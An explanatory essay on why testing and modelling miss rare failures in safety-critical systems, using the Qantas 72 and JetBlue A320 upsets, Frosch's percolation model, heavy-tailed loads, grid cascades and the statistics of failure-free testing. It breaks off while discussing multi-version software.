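# Why testing and modelling miss rare, unanticipated failures in very large systems

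## Verification, testing and rare failures: the basic ideas

Engineers check a large system, such as an airliner's flight controls or a reactor's shutdown system, by testing it and by analysing models of it. According to a long-standing argument, neither method can rule out the rare failures that cause disasters. Models leave out conditions that arise in use, and there are too few tests to catch events that occur only once in millions of operations. It is also hard to judge a system's worst cases from its good average behaviour.

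To state the argument precisely takes some vocabulary, which is easiest to learn from an accident.

### One program, many aircraft

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330, flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas flight 72, was cruising at 37,000 feet in clear weather when its nose suddenly dropped. The drop threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, according to the official summary. The aircraft's flight-control computers had commanded the dive, and neither the pilots nor turbulence had caused it.

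*In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traces the command to how the computers handled one measurement, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Too steep an angle can stall the wing, so the computers push the nose down when they detect one. Three sensor units measured the angle, and the program normally averaged the values from units 1 and 2. If either value differed greatly from those of the other two units, the program used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This was very effective against ordinary false readings, but on flight 72 unit 1 was sending repeated false spikes, and the program could not correctly handle spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

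The flaw in the program was a *fault*, a defect in a design or component. The dive was a *failure*, an event in which the system does not do what is required of it. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard account of how one leads to the other. A fault is dormant until some condition activates it. It then produces an *error*, a wrong state inside the system, but many errors never affect the system's outward behaviour. Airbus developed the A330's flight-control system in 1991 and 1992, so the fault lay dormant for about sixteen years before the first pitch-down command, which lasted less than two seconds.

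*Verification* means showing, by test, analysis or proof, that a system meets its stated requirements. *Validation* means showing that the requirements and models fit the real need and the real conditions of use. In NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification checks a system against each "shall" statement in the approved requirements, and validation checks that it does its intended job in its intended environment. An engineer could verify that the A330's program held a remembered value for 1.2 seconds after a stray reading. Validation would involve checking whether that rule suited the data that a malfunctioning sensor unit would really send. Airbus's peer reviews, safety assessment, tests and simulations did not expose the fault. The ATSB concluded that these processes had not fully covered the effects of frequent spikes from one unit.

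The fault was activated by an *operating configuration*, the particular combination of settings, components, load, environment and history in which a system runs. On flight 72, it included the program version, a sensor unit in a rare state of malfunction, and an unlucky spacing between spikes. The same malfunction had occurred on the same aircraft in 2006, and it occurred on another A330 in December 2008, but the aircraft did not pitch down either time.

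A more recent case shows how much one item in a configuration can matter. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down in cruise, and 22 people suffered minor injuries. According to Daniels's *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026), Airbus determined that a recent software release for one flight-control computer was susceptible to single high-energy particles, which can flip a bit of data from 0 to 1 or back. Airbus (2025) pointed to intense solar radiation, but the Belgian solar-research centre SIDC reports that most specialists think a cosmic ray more likely, since no solar proton event was in progress. The US investigation was still open in August 2026. Airlines removed the weakness by going back to the previous release. The recall covered around 6,000 A320s (ch-aviation, 2025).

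An *operational profile* describes how often each kind of demand and condition occurs in real use. An airliner's profile might include how much time it spends in cruise or in icing conditions, and how often and in what way its sensors go wrong. *Exposure* is the total use across all copies of a system. By the time of the ATSB's report, the A330 and the related A340 had flown more than 28 million hours, and flight 72 was the only known case in which this fault had caused a dive.

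The operational profile matters because software does not wear out. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, explains that engineers still speak of a program's *probability* of failure because they know neither which inputs will make it fail nor which inputs it will receive. Two operators running identical software can see different failure rates if one more often encounters inputs that cause failure.

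### Two purposes of testing

People test software to find and remove faults or to estimate how often it will fail. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, called these debug testing and operational testing. In debug testing, engineers favour inputs that they suspect will cause trouble, such as extreme values and heavy loads. In operational testing, the tests must resemble real use, so engineers draw inputs with the frequencies expected in service and wait for failures.

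Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, compares the difference to that between a driving lesson and a driving test. An instructor makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, so the number of botched manoeuvres in a lesson is a poor guide to the learner's future accident rate. An examiner watches something closer to ordinary driving, though still not a fair sample of it.

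The reason is visible in the formula for the failure rate. Let P(x) be the share of demand x in the operational profile, and let F(x) be 1 if the program fails on that demand and 0 if it does not. In the simplest case, the probability that the next demand ends in failure is

p = Σ P(x) · F(x),

with the sum running over all possible demands. Debug testing supplies values of F for demands that the testers chose. It supplies nothing about P. Suppose that testers try 200 hard cases and the program fails ten of them, or 5%. Suppose too that these cases fairly represent the hard ones, and that the program handles everything else correctly. If one demand in 100,000 is hard in this sense, the program will fail once in two million demands. If an operator elsewhere meets a hard case once in every thousand demands, it will fail once in 20,000. The test result is the same for both operators, and their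 failure rates differ a hundredfold.

Counting faults does not help either. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. It is also unclear what counts as one fault because, as Frankl and colleagues point out, programmers identify a fault by the change that fixes it, and a different team might have made a different change.

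Littlewood notes that attempts to fix a fault commonly introduce new ones, as happened with the A330. According to *A333, en-route, West of Learmonth Australia, 2008*, a summary of the ATSB's findings, flight tests before certification revealed a problem in the original algorithm, and the redesign that followed introduced the fault behind the 2008 dive. A count of problems found and fixed would have recorded the redesign as an improvement.

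Testers can estimate a failure rate from hard cases by running them more often than they occur in service and then weighting each result by its true frequency, a technique called importance sampling. Zhao observes that this gives an unbiased estimate under stated sampling assumptions. But testers have to know the true frequencies, and a condition that nobody thought to include gets no weight. The technique therefore works best for hazards that engineers already understand fairly well.

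Operational testing has the opposite problem. If the tests resemble real use, rare conditions are as rare in the tests as in service. A standard formula for failure-free testing shows that the time needed to demonstrate a very low failure rate becomes, in Littlewood's words, "astronomically large". Bertolino and Strigini state in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that no testing short of exhaustive testing can prove the absence of faults.

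Frankl and colleagues found no simple answer to whether debug testing or operational testing produces the more reliable program. Debug testing does well when the testers' suspicions are sound, but wastes effort when it finds failures that would hardly ever occur in service. Operational testing depends on a profile that accurately represents use. Both methods rely on people's assumptions, about what is difficult in debug testing and about what is usual in operational testing. Neither set of assumptions included false spikes 1.2 seconds apart, which came from a malfunction that the sensor's maker had neither met nor predicted.

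### How exposure makes rare events ordinary

If each operation fails with probability p, and all copies of a system together perform n operations, the expected number of failures is p × n. Even a one-in-a-million failure happens about ten times a day if the copies perform ten million operations a day. If the failures are independent, a day without any occurs about once in 22,000 days, or 60 years.

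The same arithmetic explains why people close to a system can sincerely believe it is flawless. Suppose a failure occurs on one flight in a million. An aircraft that makes four flights a day would experience it, on average, once in nearly 700 years, so hardly any crew would ever see it. A fleet of 6,000 such aircraft running the same program makes 24,000 flights a day and would experience it about every six weeks.

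Bit flips are also rare in any one chip but common across many. In *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall*, Wise (2026) cites a study in which the average graphics chip suffered one every 3.2 years. At that rate, a building with 100,000 of these chips would have about 86 a day. Most do no noticeable harm, which is one reason the harmful ones are easy to overlook.

Exposure also explains why regulators set such extreme targets. Littlewood gives the requirement for flight-critical electronics in civil aircraft as a failure rate better than one in a billion per hour, which looks absurdly strict for a single aircraft. A fleet of 6,000, each flying ten hours a day, accumulates almost 22 million hours a year, so even at one failure per billion hours it would have a failure about every 46 years.

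An expected count of failures leaves out their timing and severity. An average of ten failures a day could mean a year with none followed by 3,650 in one afternoon. This can happen when a system contains identical copies, because they share the same faults. If the condition that activates a fault reaches all the copies at once, the result is a *common-cause failure*, in which several components or copies fail together for one shared reason. Severity matters because one failure can do more damage than all the others combined when the range of outcomes has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are much more likely than under a bell curve.

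### Three kinds of rare failure

Rare failures differ in what engineers knew about them beforehand. Alderson (2024), in *Rethinking Vulnerability and Resilience for Critical Infrastructure*, separates "probable" events, for which analysts have some sense of the likelihood, from "possible" ones, which could conceivably happen but seem strange or absurd. He also warns that nobody can define all threats in advance. Together, these points suggest three kinds of rare failure: those that engineers foresaw and gave a probability, those they foresaw but dismissed, and those nobody listed.

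The A330's manufacturer foresaw that a sensor unit could fail outright, so the aircraft carried three. The manufacturer also specified how reliable each unit had to be and how often it might fail undetected. The units still met that specification after the accident.

Failures that a design team considered and dismissed are harder to document, because outsiders rarely learn about them. The A320 upset may be an example. A veteran flight-control engineer told Wise that he had not believed the particle explanation when he first heard it. But specialists already knew about the hazard. Daniels, who helped write the aviation industry's standard for airborne software, notes that European and American regulators had published guidance on it long before. When he worked on the landing-gear software of the Airbus A380 in the early 2000s, his team kept three copies of all critical data so that the program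 could detect and repair a flipped bit. He suspects that some functions in the new A320 release lacked enough protection of this kind, but he says this is a guess. Airbus has not said whether its engineers considered the risk and judged it covered, or never considered it.

The data spikes on flight 72 are an example of a failure that nobody had listed. The sensor's maker had not identified them in its safety analysis, and the unit's built-in self-tests could not detect the false readings of airspeed and wing angle. The malfunction appeared three times in more than 128 million hours of operation.

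These boundaries depend on how finely one describes an event. The A330's list included "a sensor unit fails" but not "a sensor unit sends false spikes 1.2 seconds apart and marks them as valid". If the entries are broad enough, almost any surprise can be counted as foreseen. When a manufacturer says that its analysis covered a hazard, the significance of that claim depends on how detailed the entry was.

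The dispute over testing and modelling is mostly about failures that engineers dismissed or never listed. When engineers have listed a failure and have a sound probability for it, they largely agree that they should calculate, add spare components and test. In its findings, the ATSB describes it as widely accepted that engineers cannot in practice identify every way a complex system might fail, and gives this as a reason for building in tolerance to faults. People disagree about how much the gaps in the list matter. A defender of existing practice can point out that the fault behind flight 72 caused one dive in 28 million flight hours, that the aircraft landed safely, and that the ATSB found this rate acceptable under the certification rules for an event of that severity. A critic can answer that nobody knew the rate in 1992, and that finding it took those 28 million hours of flying with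 passengers aboard.

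## Frosch on variance and disaster

Robert Frosch was a physicist who ran the US Navy's research and development in the late 1960s and led NASA from 1977 to 1981. Two ideas in his writings bear on the limits of testing. He thought a machine could pass from small failures to total collapse as abruptly as steam condenses into water. He also connected risk with how widely outcomes scatter around the expected one.

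### Collapse as a phase change

The comparison with steam comes from Frosch's *Notes toward a Theory of Accident Precursors and Catastrophic System Failure*, a short appendix to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). He reworked it as a book chapter, *Notes Toward a Theory of the Management of Vulnerability* (2006), adding anecdotes from his own experience. He presents both as pointers towards a theory rather than a complete one.

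Frosch begins with how engineers build machines, assembling parts into components, components into subassemblies, and so on up to the whole machine. Organisations are nested in the same way, since each boss has several assistants who have assistants of their own. Frosch calls such structures approximately "scale free", meaning that they look alike at every size. Mathematically, this property is described by a power law, such as f(x) = x⁻ᵃ, where doubling x divides f by 2ᵃ whatever the value of x.

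Many natural systems with this kind of structure have disturbances of every size. Frosch's examples include earthquakes, sandpiles and traffic jams, where the number of events falls as a power of their size. Physicists call these systems "self-organised critical" because they move to the edge of collapse on their own. Frosch proposes that machines reach the edge by design. Strength costs money, so engineers build "as close to catastrophe as the designer dares". The factor of safety is the distance that remains, and he specifies that this means distance from *envisioned* catastrophes.

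To show what happens near the edge, he borrows percolation theory, the mathematics of how connected paths form in a random network. Imagine a tree of junctions, each with z links, where every link fails with probability p. A string of connected failed links is an accident, and a string that runs all the way to the centre is a complete catastrophe. In an infinitely large tree, endless strings of failures cannot form until p passes the threshold

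p_c = 1/(z − 1).

The formula makes sense if one follows a single failure. When it reaches a junction along one link, it could spread along z − 1 others, and on average it spreads along m = p(z − 1) of them. Every accident dies out if m is below 1, but some spread without limit if m is above 1.

With three links at each junction, the threshold is 1/2. Below it, the average number of failed links connected to a given junction is 3p/(1 − 2p), which is 6 when p is 0.40, about 74 when p is 0.49 and about 750 when p is 0.499. Above the threshold, the chance that a given junction belongs to an endless string is 1 − ((1 − p)/p)³, or 11% when p is 0.51 and 45% when p is 0.55. An engineer who tested the links one at a time would see their failure rate rise from 49% to 51%, but could not tell from those two figures that the system had crossed a threshold. In this sense Frosch calls a catastrophic failure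 a phase change, "from organized shuttle to rubble".

At the threshold, accidents of all sizes occur. For trees like this one, the chance that an accident grows beyond s links falls only as 1/√s, so an accident a hundred times larger is only ten times rarer. Frosch takes the model as support for the "occurrence pyramid", the safety engineers' rule that many minor incidents occur for each major accident, and concludes that any occurrence may be a precursor. If so, testers could estimate the frequency of disasters from the frequency of mishaps, but they would also have to recognise which mishaps matter. The malfunction behind flight 72 caused no dive the first time it occurred.

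Frosch describes the tree as a "toy model" and says that the theory still needs testing against real accidents. Its main weakness is that nothing in the appendix shows that real machines are near the threshold. If a part fails once in a million flights, each junction would need about a million links for m to reach 1. Well below the threshold, large accidents become exponentially rare, and the resemblance to earthquakes disappears. Frosch expects machines to be close to the threshold for economic reasons. This argument is plausible for something like the thickness of a wing spar, where every extra kilogram increases fuel use, but it gives no way to measure how close a particular machine is.

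Frosch's remedies all move the system away from the threshold. Engineers can simplify the system, strengthen the elements most likely to fail, or add spare ones. Organisations can do something similar without adding staff, by letting people pass warnings outside the chain of command. Frosch cites research on aircraft carriers, where a normally hierarchical crew becomes a flat team during flight operations and authority goes to whoever sees the problem.

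### What Frosch wrote about spread

*Readings in Systems Engineering* (Hoban and Lawbaugh, 1993) reprints parts of a speech that Frosch gave to electrical engineers in New York in March 1969. Neither the reprinted parts nor the appendix contains the word "variance", but Frosch comes close to the idea in a passage about deadlines. He supposes that the date on which a team finishes a task varies around the predicted date. Engineers call the task "low risk" if the spread is narrow and "high risk" if it is wide.

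Frosch then explains that the real scatter is lopsided because schedules assume that every step succeeds and planners assess only the problems they can predict. Another "family of unpredictable problems" always causes delay, and good luck seldom makes up for it. He suggested a budget line called "allowance for stupidity and the unforeseen", which he expected an efficient review to strike out. The same reasoning applies to loads and failure rates. When engineers calculate a spread from known problems, they leave out the unknown ones, which mostly make matters worse.

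The speech draws on his experience of Navy projects. He had seen staff finish a maintenance plan for a design that the project had dropped three months earlier, because the schedule contained a maintenance milestone. Other managers were under so much pressure to match their predictions that they could not adapt a system to what they had learned. He also criticised the habit of dividing a problem into parts, solving each one and joining the solutions, because the interactions between the parts "may be as large as the subproblems". A specification similarly fixes only a limited number of points, so a product can satisfy every one of them yet fail somewhere in between.

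Frosch was especially wary of optimisation, which "may merely be the definition of which catastrophe you want to undergo". He compared an optimised system to a radio filter matched to one frequency, which works well until the enemy retunes slightly. He saw no sense in optimising a system beyond the accuracy of its requirements, and he almost never saw a requirement that came with error limits.

Frosch made these complaints as an experienced manager. He offered no data, only an impression that trouble had grown along with the use of systems engineering, and he granted that this did not prove causation. His advice in the appendix is also hard to reconcile with the speech. He recommends strengthening only the elements that analysis shows to be critical and avoiding "unnecessary" redundancy, which also optimises the system against the hazards that the analyst has thought of.

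### The same average, a different risk

Suppose the load on a structure averages 100 and the structure breaks at 130. The chance of a break then depends on how widely the load varies around its average. The usual measure of this spread is the *standard deviation*, the square root of the variance. If the loads follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average, and the chance of a break depends only on how many standard deviations lie between 100 and 130.

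| Average load | Standard deviation | Distance to 130, in standard deviations | Chance that a load breaks the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 110 | 5 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 1 in 740 |

Raising the standard deviation of the load from 5 to 10 makes a break more than a million times more likely, even though the average stays at 100. Comparing only the averages can rank two designs in the wrong order. A structure with an average load of 110 and a standard deviation of 5 is over 40 times less likely to break than one with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

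The calculated chance of a break is also very sensitive to errors in measuring the spread. If an engineer estimates the standard deviation as 5 and it is really 6, the true chance is about 290 times the calculated one. An error of that size would not be unusual in many measurements of real loads.

### When the variance misleads

All these figures depend on the bell curve. Suppose instead that the daily peak load follows the bell curve, with a standard deviation of 5, on 9,999 days out of 10,000. On the remaining day, trouble elsewhere pushes the load to 200. The structure then breaks about once every 10,000 days, or 27 years.

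An engineer who records the load for 1,000 days has a 90% chance of seeing no surge. The recorded loads will have an average of about 100 and a standard deviation of about 5, for which a bell curve gives one break in a billion days. Breaks are actually 100,000 times more frequent. Knowing the variance exactly would hardly help, because the surges that cause practically all the breaks are too rare to affect it much. Including them raises the standard deviation only to 5.1, for which the bell curve gives one break in about 500 million days.

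A smooth curve can mislead in the same way if it has a heavy tail. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard example, looks much like a bell curve in the middle but falls away far more slowly at the edges. If the loads follow this curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, the chance of exceeding 130 is about 1 in 1,050, compared with 1 in a billion on the bell curve. Testers have a better chance of discovering this mistake, because a few thousand readings would probably include a load above 130. They would get no such warning of the surges in the previous example, because the ordinary days look normal.

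Some power laws have infinite variance, for instance when the chance of an event larger than x falls as x^−1.5. One can still calculate a standard deviation from any finite record, but it never converges, because it jumps whenever a new largest event arrives, however long the record is. Frosch's tree is more extreme, because at its threshold even the average size of an accident is infinite.

### Cascades and shared causes

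Heavy tails can arise from parts that are individually well behaved. In *The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems* (2009), the physicist Crutchfield gives electricity grids as one example. Dozens of generating stations spread across a continent must stay synchronized to within tens of milliseconds, which ties distant equipment together. Crutchfield notes that measures for containing a local failure can themselves set off a chain of events that ends in a major blackout.

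When a power line carries too much current, protective equipment disconnects it before it overheats. The current then flows through other lines and raises the load on them. Suppose ten identical lines together carry 800 units, and each has a capacity of 100. If one line drops out, the other nine carry about 89 each. If two drop out, the other eight carry exactly 100. If a third drops out, the remaining seven would have to carry about 114 each, so the protective equipment disconnects them all.

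Suppose each line has an independent 1% chance of dropping out on a given day. The chance that at least three drop out, which would black out the whole system, is about 1 in 8,800. If the lines did not share their load, the whole system would go dark only if all ten dropped out on the same day, and the chance of that would be 1 in 10²⁰. Every line and protective device in this example meets its specification, so testing the parts separately would find nothing wrong, which illustrates Frosch's complaint about dividing a problem into parts.

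Lines in a real grid differ in load and spare capacity, so cascades stop at many different points. If Frosch's m is the average number of further outages that each outage causes, a cascade that begins with one outage averages 1/(1 − m) outages in total. That is two outages when m is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99. On a hot afternoon, when demand is high and spare capacity is low, m rises. Cascade sizes in the same grid can therefore have a thin tail in spring and a heavy one in August, and engineers would learn little about August from a test in spring.

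It is less certain how closely real blackouts follow a power law. In the lecture slides *System Robustness*, Dodds (2017) groups blackouts with wildfires and earthquakes as cascading failures, but says only that they "may be a power-law story". Some caution is sensible, because no blackout can be larger than the grid, and there are too few very large ones to determine the shape of the tail precisely.

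Parts can also fail together without affecting one another. If 100 machines each have a 1% chance of failing on any day, and they fail independently, ten or more will fail on the same day about once in 13 million days. But suppose a heatwave on one day in 1,000 gives every machine a 50% chance of failing, and the machines are slightly more reliable on other days, so the average is still one failure a day. Ten or more will then fail together about once in 1,000 days.

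Crutchfield blames a mistake of this kind for some of the losses in the 2008 financial crisis, when investment firms relied on instruments that assumed statistical independence. He also links the October 1987 stock market crash to portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling automatically as prices fall. It could protect one investor, but when many used it, their sales drove prices down further. He concludes that fragility is inevitable in highly complex systems. CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) expects accidents from interacting military technologies for similar reasons. Crutchfield's evidence that fragility is inevitable is thin. He lists systems that collapsed without counting those that held up, and he acknowledges that the step from "more structured" to "more fragile" requires technical conditions that he does not spell out.

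Heavy tails can also arise in a system that is not near Frosch's threshold. Dodds describes Jean Carlson and John Doyle's theory of "highly optimized tolerance", in which good design produces heavy tails. The standard example is a forest where a planner places firebreaks to save as many trees as possible, on average, from a single spark.

In a simplified version, a row of 1,000 trees has 50 firebreaks, and 99% of sparks land in the left half. The plan with the lowest average loss divides the left half into 46 blocks of about 11 trees and the right half into five blocks of 100. A spark then burns about 12 trees on average, compared with nearly 20 if the firebreaks are evenly spaced. But the worst fire burns 100 trees instead of 20. If the weather changes and half the sparks begin to land on the right, the plan's average loss rises to about 55 trees, while the average with even spacing stays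 at nearly 20. Frosch warned in 1969 about planners who, like this one, choose which catastrophe to undergo.

Variance can sometimes give advance warning. Crutchfield points out that a system moving from one stable pattern of behaviour to another passes through a state in which small disturbances have larger effects, so its fluctuations grow. An operator who sees the readings become more erratic, with no change in their average, may have time to act. The warning helps with gradual changes, but not with a sudden shock from outside, such as the surge to 200 in the earlier example.

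### Safety margins and their limits

The natural reply is that engineers have always dealt with variation by adding strength. If measurements show a standard deviation of 10 instead of 5, they can raise the breaking point from 130 to 160. This restores the margin of six standard deviations and, on a bell curve, the 1 in a billion chance of failure. An article from the National Academy of Engineering argues that engineers can anticipate many kinds of rare failure while acknowledging uncertainty, and that talk of "black swans" after the event is often a poor excuse for not having done so. It recommends Bayesian probability, which accounts for both randomness and gaps in knowledge and updates the estimate as evidence arrives.

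This reply works well when engineers have a long record of the load and know what limits it. A fuse, for example, caps the current in a circuit, so the distribution has no tail beyond that point. In a network, however, cutting off the tail in one place can lengthen it in another, as happened with the power lines.

Margins also help against cascades, provided that the initial failures are independent. If each of the ten lines could carry 115 units instead of 100, the system would survive three outages and black out only after a fourth. The chance of a total blackout would fall from 1 in 8,800 a day to about 1 in 500,000. But if a storm takes out five lines at once every 5,000 days, the extra capacity would not prevent that blackout, and such storms would then cause nearly all the blackouts. Engineers have to know about the storm before they can choose the right margin. The National Academy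 of Engineering article similarly acknowledges that there may be an undiscovered scenario in which failure is more likely than anyone had believed.

The reply fails when nobody knows the shape of the tail. For the structure with an average load of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, a breaking point of 130 gives a 1-in-a-billion chance of failure if loads follow a bell curve. If they follow the heavy-tailed curve, the chance is about 1 in 1,050, and doubling the margin by raising the breaking point to 160 reduces it only to about 1 in 8,200. Reaching 1 in a billion would require a breaking point of about 3,080. Engineers can stop far short of that figure if they know what physically limits the load. Otherwise, they can still add strength, but they cannot calculate how much safer this makes the structure.

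## The statistical case that testing cannot reveal very rare failures

Engineers who do not know the shape of a distribution's tail cannot calculate how often a system will fail, but they can try to measure it by running the finished system under realistic conditions and counting the failures. When failures are very rare, the count is almost always zero, so the test is only as useful as what engineers can conclude from seeing no failures.

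### What a clean run supports

If a system has a chance p of failing on any one trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails on average once in a million trials will get through 1,000 trials without a failure 99.9% of the time, and through a million 37% of the time.

Testers who see a clean run can rule out only those values of p that would have made it surprising. At 95% confidence, the usual convention, they rule out any p that gives a clean run less than a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

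n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

so n clean trials support only the claim that p is below about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, used the formula to plan tests of software that estimates shoppers' ages. To support an error rate below one in 500 at 95% confidence, the software must classify about 1,500 under-age faces in a row correctly.

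The number of tests needed to demonstrate modest reliability is manageable. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a utility that wanted to show that a reactor's shutdown software would fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. Showing this with 99% confidence took 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. The target was modest because the reactor had other protection, including a simple second shutdown system with no software.

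If a system runs continuously and fails at a rate of r per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). Setting this to 1% gives t = 4.6/r. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the hours needed for rates down to one failure in 100 million hours. The last row below applies the formula to one failure in a billion hours, the requirement for flight-critical electronics.

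| Failure rate to be shown | Failure-free hours needed (99% confidence) | Time on one copy | Time on 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 46,000 | 5 years | 2 days |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 4.6 million | 525 years | 6 months |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years | 525 years |

Even a fleet of 6,000 airliners, each flying ten hours a day, would need 210 years without a failure to support the last figure. The A330 and A340 had flown 28 million hours by the time of the report on flight 72. Even without the dive, those hours would have shown only that the failure rate was below one per six million hours.

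Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, calculated a still longer time in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). For a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure if they ran one copy of the system, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Butler and Finelli add that such systems usually cost too much for testers to run more than ten copies.

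Systems that receive inputs infrequently can be tested much faster than they run in service. Butler and Finelli consider a test that takes a tenth of a second per input. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it this way saves no time. If a system received only one input an hour, the 1.14 million years of testing would shrink to 32 years, and at one input a day they would shrink to 16 months. This helps with a reactor's shutdown system, which rarely has to act. In practice the saving is smaller, because slow systems tend to do more work on each input and testers have to check every answer.

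These limits apply to operational testing. In debug testing, a tester can find a one-in-a-billion fault in an afternoon. Feeding the A330's program false spikes 1.2 seconds apart would probably have exposed the fault behind flight 72. The formulas limit what testers can conclude from tests that find nothing.

### Starting from near ignorance

A passenger would rather know the chance that the system will keep working than a confidence bound on its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that chance in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives.

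To represent near ignorance, they treated every failure rate λ as equally plausible at the start. After t₀ hours without a failure, high rates become less believable, and the weight on each rate is proportional to e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving another t hours at a given rate is e^(−λt). Averaging this over all the rates, with those weights, gives

chance of another t failure-free hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

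After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t₀ hours without one is one half. An observer who has seen 1,000 failure-free hours should therefore assign a 50% chance to another 1,000, a 9% chance to another 10,000 and a 0.1% chance to another million. The observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before assigning a 50% chance to another billion.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that the flat starting belief is unrealistic, since it treats 1,000 failures an hour as no less plausible than one failure in 1,000 hours. They therefore worked out what an observer would have to believe beforehand to give a system a 50% chance of lasting a million hours after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure. In one of their examples, the observer gives it a 46% chance before the test, and the test raises this to 50%. Almost all the final confidence came from the starting belief, so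 anyone who wants to claim more needs strong evidence from another source. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a developer's record would be enough. If the observer again starts from ignorance, ten successes in ten projects give only an 11-in-12 chance that the next project will succeed.

Software can still be very reliable even when testing cannot show it. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that nobody could have known the switches were this reliable before they had been used extensively. Butler and Finelli predicted that, without a major change in methods, major disasters were "almost certain to occur with increasing frequency". The arithmetic does not imply this, because it limits only what engineers can know about a system's reliability. Three years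 later Littlewood described catastrophic failures caused by software as "surprisingly rare", though he thought it rash to assume that this would continue.

### Removing faults one at a time

Testing also improves a program, because programmers repair each fault that causes a failure. Statisticians have built "reliability growth models" that use the times between successive failures to estimate how reliable the program has become. Littlewood and Strigini consider these models accurate in many cases, if the tests resemble real use and the reliability target is modest.

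Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. On a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. This less than fourfold improvement took almost 12 times as much total running time. Progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, and once programmers have removed them, the remaining faults take longer to find and each matters less.

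Butler and Finelli extended such a trend using data from an experiment in which each repair to a program cut its failure rate about fourfold on average. After six repairs, the program failed once in 1,300 inputs. Even if every later repair were as effective, the program would need 23 of them to meet the target of one failure in a billion flights. Finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. The results for five other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

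In Adams's IBM study, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years, or 44 million hours. This gives an idea of what remains after the easily found faults have been removed. If the failure were catastrophic, a single fault of this kind would cause failures at 23 times the rate allowed for flight-critical electronics.

Repairing the few such faults that testing finds also does little to improve reliability. If a product has 1,000 of these faults and no others, each copy fails about once in five years. Testers who run ten copies for a year will see about two failures. If they repair both faults perfectly, 998 remain and the failure rate drops by 0.2%. When 10,000 customers then use the product for a year, they will see about 2,000 failures, caused by more than 800 different faults.

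Adams's data also show that a small proportion of the faults caused most of the failures in service, so finding those faults early brings a large improvement. But Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, give a further reason not to rely on fault counts. In two releases of a large commercial system, almost all the faults found before release were in modules that then had hardly any faults in service. Testers may have examined those modules more thoroughly, but Fenton and Neil had no data on testing effort and could not check.

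Once the remaining faults are rare enough, repairing one may cause more failures than it prevents. Removing a fault that causes a failure once every 5,000 years prevents an average of 0.0002 failures a year in each copy of the system. If the repair has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that causes a failure every five years, it adds an average of 0.002 failures a year, ten times as many as it prevents. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems reach a stage at which a repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

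Repairs also complicate acceptance tests. If the reactor's shutdown software fails its test and programmers remove the fault, Littlewood and Wright show that making the new version restart the same test from zero can be too lenient. A program that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of getting through 4,603 of them. If its makers could keep retaking the test, they would have an even chance of passing by the 69th attempt without making the program any more reliable.

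Littlewood and Wright propose using the earlier failure as evidence when deciding how long to test the repaired software. If the original version failed on the first demand, the repaired version must complete 6,634 demands without a failure. If it failed on the 1,000th, the repaired version must complete 5,635, and if it failed at the end of the test, after about 4,600 demands, 2,033 are enough. Even these rules do not account for the possibility that the repair made the software worse.

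### Several programs in place of one

Another proposal is to have separate teams write three versions of a program from the same specification and let the system follow the majority. The appeal, Butler and Finelli explain, is that testers would only have to show that each version fails less than once in a million runs, which takes weeks or months. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, this is about one system failure in 93 million hours.

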